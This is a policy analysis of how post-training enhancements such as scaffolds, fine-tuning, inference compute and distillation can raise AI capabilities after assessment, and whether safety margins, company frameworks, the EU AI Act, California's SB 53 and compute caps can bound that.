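METR recommended a safety margin because the developer may improve the model before the next test, and outsiders may improve it too, particularly if they steal the weights. In the example protocol from METR (2024), the assessor measures a score, raises it to allow for later gains, and compares the higher figure with the danger threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer that wants to publish weights has to allow for fine-tuning by other people, while one that plans a larger model has to allow for the extra training.

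The protocol sorts tasks into levels, with the tasks in each level taking people about four times as long as those in the level below. The assessor adds up the average success rates at all levels to get a total, L, and converts it into a horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

If a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels, and on none at higher levels, its L is 3.34 and its horizon is about 1.7 hours. A margin of one level would cover any enhancement that lengthened the horizon up to fourfold. A sixfold gain, like the one AISI got from a larger token budget, would need a margin of about 1.3 levels.

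METR did not recommend a general size for the margin. It gave only what it called a very conservative bound: a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. Frontier models passed the one-hour mark long ago, so the bound no longer helps in assessing them.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to reassess its models after every fourfold rise in *effective compute*, or every three months to catch other improvements. Effective compute counts both additional computation and better algorithms, so a fourfold rise means an improvement equal to four times the training compute. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level it tested for and the dangerous one.

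These numbers are consistent if enhancements are worth a factor of three a year, as Anthropic informally estimated. Three months of enhancements would then be worth a factor of about 1.3. Multiplied by a fourfold rise in effective compute, that makes 5.3, just inside the buffer. Six months of enhancements would be worth a factor of 1.7, and the same fourfold rise would bring the total to 6.9, which exceeds the buffer. If enhancements arrived twice as fast, three months would be enough to exceed it.

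In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, having found that the shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. This suggests that a precise margin is much harder to measure than to promise. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers, though Anthropic thought the resulting risk was low.

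Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) replaced the buffer with a verbal standard. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The policy defined these as methods that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. It also left a margin, of unspecified size, in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service in the months after the test. If the company could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible default because it made uncertainty a reason for stronger safeguards.

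Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has no numerical margin either. It recommends that frontier developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet all of the policy's industry-wide recommendations if its competitors do not.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also avoid giving a general figure for later gains. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in use. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 relies on alert thresholds meant to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

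The companies may be right not to put a number on the margin, since no one can predict these gains well. But outsiders can't easily check a margin without a number, so a company could shrink it under commercial pressure without visibly breaking a promise.

### What prompts a new assessment?

A developer can reassess a model after a fixed time, after a measured improvement, or after a change in what the model can do or who can use it. The companies combine these triggers differently.

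| Framework | What prompts a new assessment | Does a new scaffold or tool count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Yes, at the next three-month assessment |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated enhancements | Yes, once six months have passed |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | Not by itself, though the next report may cover it |
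| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, or a significant change in how an existing one is available | Yes, if it makes the earlier assessment out of date |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Unclear, because the rule refers to versions of the model |

Anthropic measured enhancements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. This method is crude, but it does not depend on anyone noticing an improvement. The current Risk Reports have the same advantage because they cover every model that Anthropic offers to the public, so Anthropic reviews an old model again even if its weights have not changed. Between reports, however, Anthropic does an extra analysis only when it launches a model it considers "significantly more capable", so a powerful new tool for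 an old model would not prompt one.

OpenAI's rule, as written, is broader. Its examples of a significant change include allowing customers to fine-tune a model, publishing the weights and adding major features. The company still has to judge whether a change is significant, and it could easily misjudge one that looks small, such as Sol's two memory settings.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, four of which directly concern later gains.

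| Criterion | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying that elicitation is thorough enough | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Stating how often to evaluate | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| Accounting for post-training enhancements | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| Tracking outside changes, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | Ten companies at 10% or less |

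Microsoft received its 50% score for promising to re-evaluate models at least every six months to see what fine-tuning and tools had added. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised an evaluation every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Most of the others did not commit to regular evaluations.

These grades apply to written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic scored 100% on frequency because it specified both a time interval and a rise in compute as triggers, but two months after the review it rewrote its policy and dropped the compute trigger. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Anthropic did explain its rewrite, arguing that a developer that held back alone might let less careful ones set the pace.

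### Watching the system in use

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see much of what customers do with it. It might notice that customers regularly use the model to complete tasks that assessors had judged too hard for it, or that a new scaffold has made a certain kind of misuse easier. The developer can then repeat the tests, add safeguards or withdraw the model.

For models that needed its stricter safeguards, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted level of risk, and then to review the system regularly. The evidence could include past usage and the results of offering rewards to people who find ways around the safeguards. This rule is useful because committing to the evidence beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

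Monitoring works much less well against people who hide what they are doing. An attacker can split a dangerous job into requests that look harmless, or send parts of it to different companies. If the attacker has the weights, the developer can't see how the model is used at all. Redwood Research's advice to keep repeating tests as methods improve therefore works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still act on a bad result.

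Companies may also watch for too narrow a range of dangers. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on having an internal process for identifying new kinds of risk after release. Meta did better than most, but its process for adding a new risk started only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. By then, the model might already have given attackers substantial help with individual steps.

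Developers could learn more by following what others publish. For example, outsiders' scaffolds got near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a good reason to rerun the safety tests with similar methods, even if the developer had changed nothing. But people who build scaffolds for attacks have no reason to publish their scores.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into this category. As Stelling and colleagues explain, providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risk.

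The Code, published in July 2025, calls for all four kinds of protection. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, try to prevent the model from deceiving them during tests, and match what realistic attackers could get out of it. They must also include a safety margin for improvements made after the assessment and for anything the tests may have missed. The Code does not set the size of this margin, a weakness it shares with the companies' own policies.

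A company that has signed the Code must update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that a material change has undermined the case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further post-training, access to additional tools and more inference compute. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. It must also keep monitoring the model after release. The Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including with fines, from August 2026.

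The rules are much looser for other people who improve the model. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

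The rule avoids burdening thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach the threshold. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. On Davidson and colleagues' figures, a modifier could use 1% of the original training compute to make an improvement equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, and stay far below the threshold. Better prompts and scaffolds do not count under the rule at all, because they use no training compute.

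The original provider can't use the one-third threshold to avoid its existing obligations, because the guidelines count its later training as part of the same model's life.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would therefore become a frontier model if its developer later used another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Including later training in the total matters more as developers move compute from pre-training to post-training.

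A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law therefore lets each large developer set its own threshold for disclosing later changes. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

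This law also does not cover most outsiders. It applies to developers who have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model themselves. Someone who spends a little on fine-tuning another company's model does not appear to be covered.

### A cheap enhancement that crosses no line

Suppose Heron's developer trained it with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and published the weights in January, after the assessment. In March, an outside company trains Heron to use a scaffold designed for hacking and sells access to the new system in Europe and California. It scores 55% on the hacking exercises, above the danger threshold of 50%.

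Suppose the company used as much computing as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which took 512 chips 198 hours and cost about $202,000. Even if every chip had run at its full speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the total would have been 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the computing used for Heron's original training.

The European threshold for this modification would be a third of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could repeat its training run about 180 times before reaching that threshold. In California, the company is several hundred times below the 10^26 threshold, and the original developer has not deployed a modified version.

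The developer's own policy probably wouldn't prompt a new test either. Only two months have passed, so neither a three-month nor a six-month interval has run out. The developer has not launched a new model, trained the old one further or added a tool. Even a rule that called for a new test after a fourfold rise in effective compute would not apply if it covered only the developer's own versions.

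If Heron's developer had signed the EU Code, it might have to update its report once it had reason to believe that its case for safety no longer held. But the developer would first have to learn about the new system, and by then it could not recall the weights.

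## Does a cap on the base model bound what deployed systems can do?

None of the current rules stopped the hacking version of Heron. A cap on the base model would act earlier. If nobody may train a base model above a certain level, perhaps nobody can turn a permitted model into a dangerous system. That depends on how much capability people can add after pre-training and how far below the dangerous level the cap is set.

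### The condition for a cap to hold

A cap limits deployed systems if a model assessed at the cap would stay below the dangerous level even after the largest gain that anyone with access could achieve while someone can still run it. The largest gain matters, rather than the typical user's, because one skilled group is enough to push the model past that level.

Measured in training compute, gains multiply instead of adding. Let M be the margin, which is the dangerous level divided by the assessed level, and let G be the total gain. The cap holds while G is smaller than M. If new methods multiply a fixed model's level by g every year, then G after t years is g^t, and the margin runs out when

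t = log M / log g

With a fourfold margin and Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold yearly gain, t is 1.26 years, or about 15 months. The table shows t for other margins and yearly gains.

| Margin | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | Ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 41 months | 15 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 68 months | 25 months | 13 months |
| 100 times | 136 months | 50 months | 25 months |

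Raising the margin from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the time it lasts, so a regulator cannot easily gain decades of safety by enlarging it.

Both figures are uncertain. The threefold rate may be too high for one old set of weights. The margin depends on how much training compute it takes to reach the dangerous level, which no one has measured. The dangerous level can also change. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that risk depends not only on capability but also on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society copes with attacks. For example, if companies patch their software faster, a hacking system has to be more capable before it is dangerous.

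The formula's least realistic feature is probably its smooth growth. Gains for a fixed model seem to come in jumps, and a jump like reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimates was worth about ten times the training compute, would use up a fourfold margin at once. A faulty scaffold may also lead the assessor to underestimate the model. If it does so by a factor of two, a fourfold margin is really twofold and lasts less than eight months at the threefold rate. But gains may have a ceiling. If no method could get more than a threefold gain out of a particular base model, a fourfold margin would never run out, however quickly new methods appeared.

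A cap on training compute also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep learning to train better base models with the same compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend of the compute needed for a given capability falling threefold each year. This figure is about new models, so it is separate from Anthropic's estimate. If both trends continued, the best system anyone could build under an unchanged compute cap would improve ninefold a year, and a fourfold margin would last about eight months.

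### Reasons to think a cap would fail

People who doubt that a cap would work argue that enhancements are cheap, that many people can make them, and that people often discover them after a model's release.

There is good evidence that enhancements take little compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. The reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. However, part of the gain came from longer reasoning at the time of use.

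Some enhancements at the frontier now require a lot of compute. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training. Finding a new method can also take many failed experiments. But copying a known method takes far fewer resources, and copying matters more for a cap because a group with a permitted model can wait for someone else to do the research.

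Many people can make the simpler enhancements, though retraining a model without restrictions requires its weights. Once a good scaffold or set of training examples is public, using it takes much less skill than creating it.

People also find enhancements after release. Developers published many base models before reasoning training became common in late 2024, so no assessor of those models could have tested for its effects.

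But all three claims can be true while a cap still holds. They imply that the total gain is greater than one and that it grows, but not that it exceeds the margin. For example, a thousand people might each find a low-cost enhancement, but the gains might not add up because all the enhancements fix the same weakness.

### Reasons to think a cap would work

Supporters of a cap expect the total gain to stay modest. Some enhancements, such as repairing a faulty scaffold, can be made only once. Davidson and colleagues put majority voting and picking the best of several answers in this group, because there may not be a much better way to choose among finished answers. They expected tools, training data and agent designs to keep improving. Gains from particular techniques do level off, as AISI and Ruiloba Portilla both observed for inference compute. The total gain from all techniques is much less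 certain to level off, because a new kind of enhancement can restart growth.

A second argument is that many enhancements are narrow, so a capped model won't become better at everything. This is a good reason to expect a cap to limit dangers that require broad ability, such as a system that could run a research laboratory or a long military campaign by itself. But the argument doesn't apply to dangers that need only one skill. A scaffold that only finds flaws in one type of industrial controller could still cause a disaster.

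Cost and skill keep many people out. AISI's runs cost $10 on average, so using 10,000 times as much computation would cost $100,000 per attempt. That would stop nearly all lone criminals, but not a government or a large criminal organisation. A cap whose safety depends on cost therefore protects only against attackers who can't afford the computation, and this protection weakens as prices fall.

The last argument, which has decent evidence behind it, is that a weaker base model may not support the best enhancements. Small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use tools at all, and chain-of-thought prompting helped larger models more. According to Epoch AI's policy article, reasoning training also depends on a strong pre-trained model. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models, the larger of which had nine times the training compute. The larger model gained about five times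 as much per additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

How much this helps depends on where the cap is. A cap far below today's frontier might leave only models that can't make good use of the newest methods. It would be easier to agree on a cap near the frontier, but that leaves base models that already support every known enhancement. Distillation from a strong teacher also weakens the argument.

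### Can inference compute carry a small model past a large one?

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that growing use of inference compute complicates every rule based on training compute. Such rules rest on the assumption that a model trained with less compute is less capable. If users can make a model more capable by using more inference compute, a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. Someone with only a few important tasks could afford an even larger increase, perhaps 100,000-fold.

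The exchange rate in this example is reasonable, since the estimate Ord cites implies a gain of 81 to 10,000 times. It is more doubtful that one model can keep gaining over such a wide range. Ord accepts that getting past the usual plateaus takes substantial research. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, which he takes as a sign that the range is growing. But these are different models, so the comparison does not show a single model improving across the whole range.

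Ruiloba Portilla concluded that the published results somewhat weaken the worry about a 10^24 model reaching the 10^27 level. However, the analysis covered only single runs, not making repeated attempts and selecting the best result, which gave AlphaCode a very large benefit. Ord's example is therefore most plausible for tasks where the user can check answers automatically, including a good deal of hacking.

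Ord also describes a way to make such gains permanent. A developer lets a model reason at great length, trains a new version to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. After 40 days, it was rated 5,185 when it could search through possible moves, compared with 3,739 for the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the final network still played at a professional level, with a rating of 3,055.

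Nobody has shown publicly that the same loop works as well for language models, and it might stall after a few rounds, particularly on tasks where no program can check the answers. If it did work, a developer could keep improving a model without a larger pre-training run. Ruiloba Portilla considers this the more serious threat to training thresholds, because the cost of generating good reasoning to train on is falling fast.

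#### A filter and a ceiling

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an *initial filter*. Regulators can estimate training compute before a run begins, measure it cheaply and check it without seeing a company's secrets. A developer can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. The threshold identifies the models that deserve attention, and capability tests then determine what safeguards each one needs. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly treats a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny.

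Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because the known laws relating compute to performance were about pre-training, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute, and people fine-tune models so often that measuring every version would be impractical. They wrote in 2024, before reasoning models, and Grok 4 shows that the 1% figure no longer holds for some frontier developers. The impracticality of measuring every version is still a good reason to exempt small businesses that fine-tune a model, but the developer's own huge reinforcement learning run should not be ignored on those grounds.

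They did allow for enhancements by suggesting that regulators include a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude when choosing the threshold. At a threefold yearly gain, enhancements would use up that buffer in 25 months. They expected enhancements to improve models gradually, without letting a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger ones.

That prediction has held up fairly well as a claim about the order in which models rank. Ord agrees that the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training compute, since they can use extra inference compute too, and for this reason does not recommend abandoning thresholds. (Ord's wording became milder with time. Ruiloba Portilla quotes an earlier passage saying that inference scaling could "derail the current paradigm", and the version that Forethought published in February 2025 also made a stronger claim about how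 far it would reduce the importance of open weights.)

A compute threshold works as a filter if the models above it are usually the most capable, but it works as a cap only if every model below it stays safe in absolute terms. Heim and Koessler explicitly accept that enhancements can raise absolute capability, and under a cap there would be no larger models for an enhanced one to fall behind. The best argument for using compute thresholds as a filter therefore gives little support for using them as a cap.

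Even as a filter, a threshold can miss important models. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, well under the European threshold of 10^25. Caparelli Piochi attributes this to inference compute, but the evidence for that is weak because DeepSeek also changed the weights through reinforcement learning. The example is still good evidence that a model can match the leading models of its day while staying under the threshold.

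### What exactly should a cap limit?

A cap could apply to training compute, to a test score or to the finished system. Each choice leaves different enhancements outside.

| What the cap limits | What slips past it |
|---|---|
| Pre-training compute | Better pre-training methods, and every enhancement made afterwards |
| All training compute | Cheap fine-tuning, distillation if the teacher does not count, and everything that leaves the weights alone |
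| The base model's test score | Every enhancement made after the test |
| The best score under strong elicitation | Methods found later, larger budgets than the tester's, and training by stronger teachers |
| The whole deployed system | Systems that their owners hide, and jobs that attackers split between several permitted systems |

The base model's score is probably the worst of the five measures, though it looks like the most direct. GPT-4's base model did so badly on METR's tasks that almost any cap on this score would have allowed it, along with every system people later built from it. The score does reflect better pre-training methods, which a compute cap misses.

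The best score under strong elicitation is much more informative because it includes the known enhancements, so the margin has to cover only what people discover or can afford later. Its main weakness is that an assessor can measure it only once the model exists, and by then someone could steal the model or the developer could be using it internally. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A regulator could use a compute limit to restrict what developers may train and an elicited score to decide what they may release.

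Compute limits also depend on what counts. Epoch AI's policy article describes several uses of compute that a simple total can leave out:

- A teacher model's training, even though it largely determines what the student can learn.
- Training the *reward models*, which grade answers during reinforcement learning.
- Text that one model writes to train another. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing this text took about a quarter as much compute as the pre-training budget. The EU's AI Act counts it, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not.

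The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out a stricter way of counting training compute in an appendix to his essay *Keep the Future Human*. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used for the original training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the data. A distilled model's total also includes the compute used to train its teacher. Under this rule, the total for s1, a model whose fine-tuning took little compute, would include all the training compute of the Gemini model that generated its examples.

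This closes the gap that distillation leaves, but even a weak student that learned one narrow skill from a frontier model would then count as a frontier model. The person training the student would often not know the teacher's total, because companies rarely publish such figures.

### Hosted, published and stolen weights

Developers that keep a model's weights on their own servers can limit or withdraw the model when the margin shrinks. Davidson and colleagues argue that developers who monitor use and react this way may need a smaller safety buffer.

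Under the formula, the required margin grows quickly with the time a model stays available. If methods improve threefold a year and the developer is certain to withdraw the model after one year, a margin of slightly more than three is enough. For two years, the margin has to be nine. Published weights have no withdrawal date, and five years at the same rate would require a margin of 243. The threefold rate probably would not last that long for one set of weights, but a rule for published models has to rely on that guess, unlike a rule for hosted models.

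A lower cap would therefore make sense for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. A single cap would be either too loose for those models or stricter than necessary for hosted ones.

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it, but it first has to notice the problem, and it may then delay because withdrawing a popular model is expensive and annoys customers. Withdrawal also doesn't affect models that others have already trained on the hosted model's answers, so part of its ability can spread even if its weights never leak.

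A developer whose weights are stolen may not know that it has lost control of them. Ord thinks greater reliance on inference compute makes theft somewhat less attractive, since a thief who wants to run a large service still has to pay for all the computation. The same is true of people who download published weights. But this expense hardly affects someone who wants help with a single weapon, because they can afford to pay more per task. For that person, inference scaling also makes more models worth stealing.

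### Two proposals that reach beyond pre-training

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes limits on both training and running AI systems. According to the chapter *How to not build AGI*, no more than 10^27 FLOP in total should go into any model's output, and no system should run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Regulators could adjust the limits later.

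The speed limit is very high compared with the enhancements that worry assessors today. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs just under 10^15 operations per second, so one system could run about 100,000 of them at full speed without exceeding the limit. An attacker who spends $1,000 on an attempt could rent about 500 H100s for an hour at $2 each, which is half a percent of the limit. Aguirre's main aim is to prevent runaway progress to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the proposed limits suit that aim. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit, unless quite low, is unlikely to prevent other powerful and disruptive systems, and so also proposes strict legal liability and licensing.

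Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the treaty as one example of an agreement to do so. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would separately limit further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10^23 FLOP. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that many of these models are public and that governments cannot stop people from using them, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

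The post-training limit would catch some important enhancements and miss others. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used at most 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If the chips averaged half their full speed, it used about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still over the limit. Fine-tuning s1 took about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/4,000 of the limit and 1/400 of the monitoring threshold.

DeepSeek's larger distillation into a Qwen model would probably go unmonitored too. The usual estimate is six operations per weight for each training token, so a model with 32 billion weights needs about 1.9 × 10^11 operations per token. Even if each of the 800,000 examples had 10,000 tokens and was used three times, the total would be about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the monitoring threshold.

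Another weak point is that the draft allows people to keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside the monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which they consider somewhat impractical. But by the same calculation, the chips would reach the 10^23 limit on post-training in about ten weeks, so a group could break that limit without being monitored.

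The draft's one major advantage over an ordinary cap is that it also tries to slow the discovery of new methods. It would ban certain research on frontier AI, so it would reduce g in the formula as well as limit the starting level. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, partly because a breakthrough in fine-tuning or inference could undermine the treaty with little warning. To show how large a single advance can be, they cite an estimate that the *transformer*, the design behind modern language models, cut the training compute needed by a factor of about seven. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that do not change the weights, such as prompting, so work on prompts could continue, and work on many scaffolds probably could too.

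Scher and colleagues also want the halt to start before anyone has trained a model that could become catastrophic through inference alone. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, and the researchers expect those controls to be more invasive.

### What it would cost to cap whole systems

A cap on the whole deployed system comes closest to limiting what matters, but it is also the hardest to comply with. A small company changes its system whenever it connects a model to a database, rewrites a prompt or raises the token budget. If each change required a new assessment, the company would spend more time on testing than on the product. Heim and Koessler thought measuring compute and repeating the tests for every fine-tuned version would be extremely burdensome, and there are many more prompts and scaffolds than fine-tuned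 models.

Such a cap would also block useful improvements. Tools that help a model read charts are as useful to an engineer as to a criminal, and a rule about the system's general capability could not separate the two uses. To reduce this problem, the draft treaty exempts uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but someone still has to decide which systems qualify.

Enforcement would require monitoring how people use AI. Aguirre proposes building the controls into the chips. Each chip could run only for a licensed amount of computation before needing new permission, so a regulator could switch off a model by withholding permission. The chips would report how much they compute without revealing data or models. If this worked everywhere, it would partly solve the problem of published weights, since people who had the weights could not run them at scale.

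Aguirre believes the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that a capable government could not secretly defeat. In the meantime, they would gather nearly all AI chips in facilities that inspectors can visit. Their estimate seems safer for a treaty between rivals, who would have strong reasons to cheat.

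Counting operations protects privacy fairly well, but an inspector who only counts operations can't distinguish a hacking scaffold from an accounting program that uses the same amount of computation. To find the scaffold, the inspector would have to read prompts and follow what the system does, which would expose private conversations and business secrets. Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance even to the milder version. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the system they propose for monitoring chips and researchers, but they think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

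Enforcement also gets harder over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, hardware equal to 16 H100s would cost about $125,000 in late 2029, a quarter of its 2025 price. A fixed limit would then cover many more owners, and Aguirre warns that it could eventually apply to single chips. Inference makes enforcement harder still, because users can spread it over many small data centres, while a large training run works best in one place.

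One reader, commenting on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds, thought 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough to build superintelligence. The reader concluded that nobody could practically enforce a limit that low, so governments should choose a plan that does not depend on such a limit.

Caparelli Piochi proposes a much lighter approach. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget customers can select, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. This would clearly improve on testing at a single small budget, and it puts the work on companies that already run the models. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that the proposal does not address distillation. For published weights, the developer could only recommend a budget in the model's documentation, and anyone who downloaded the weights could ignore it.
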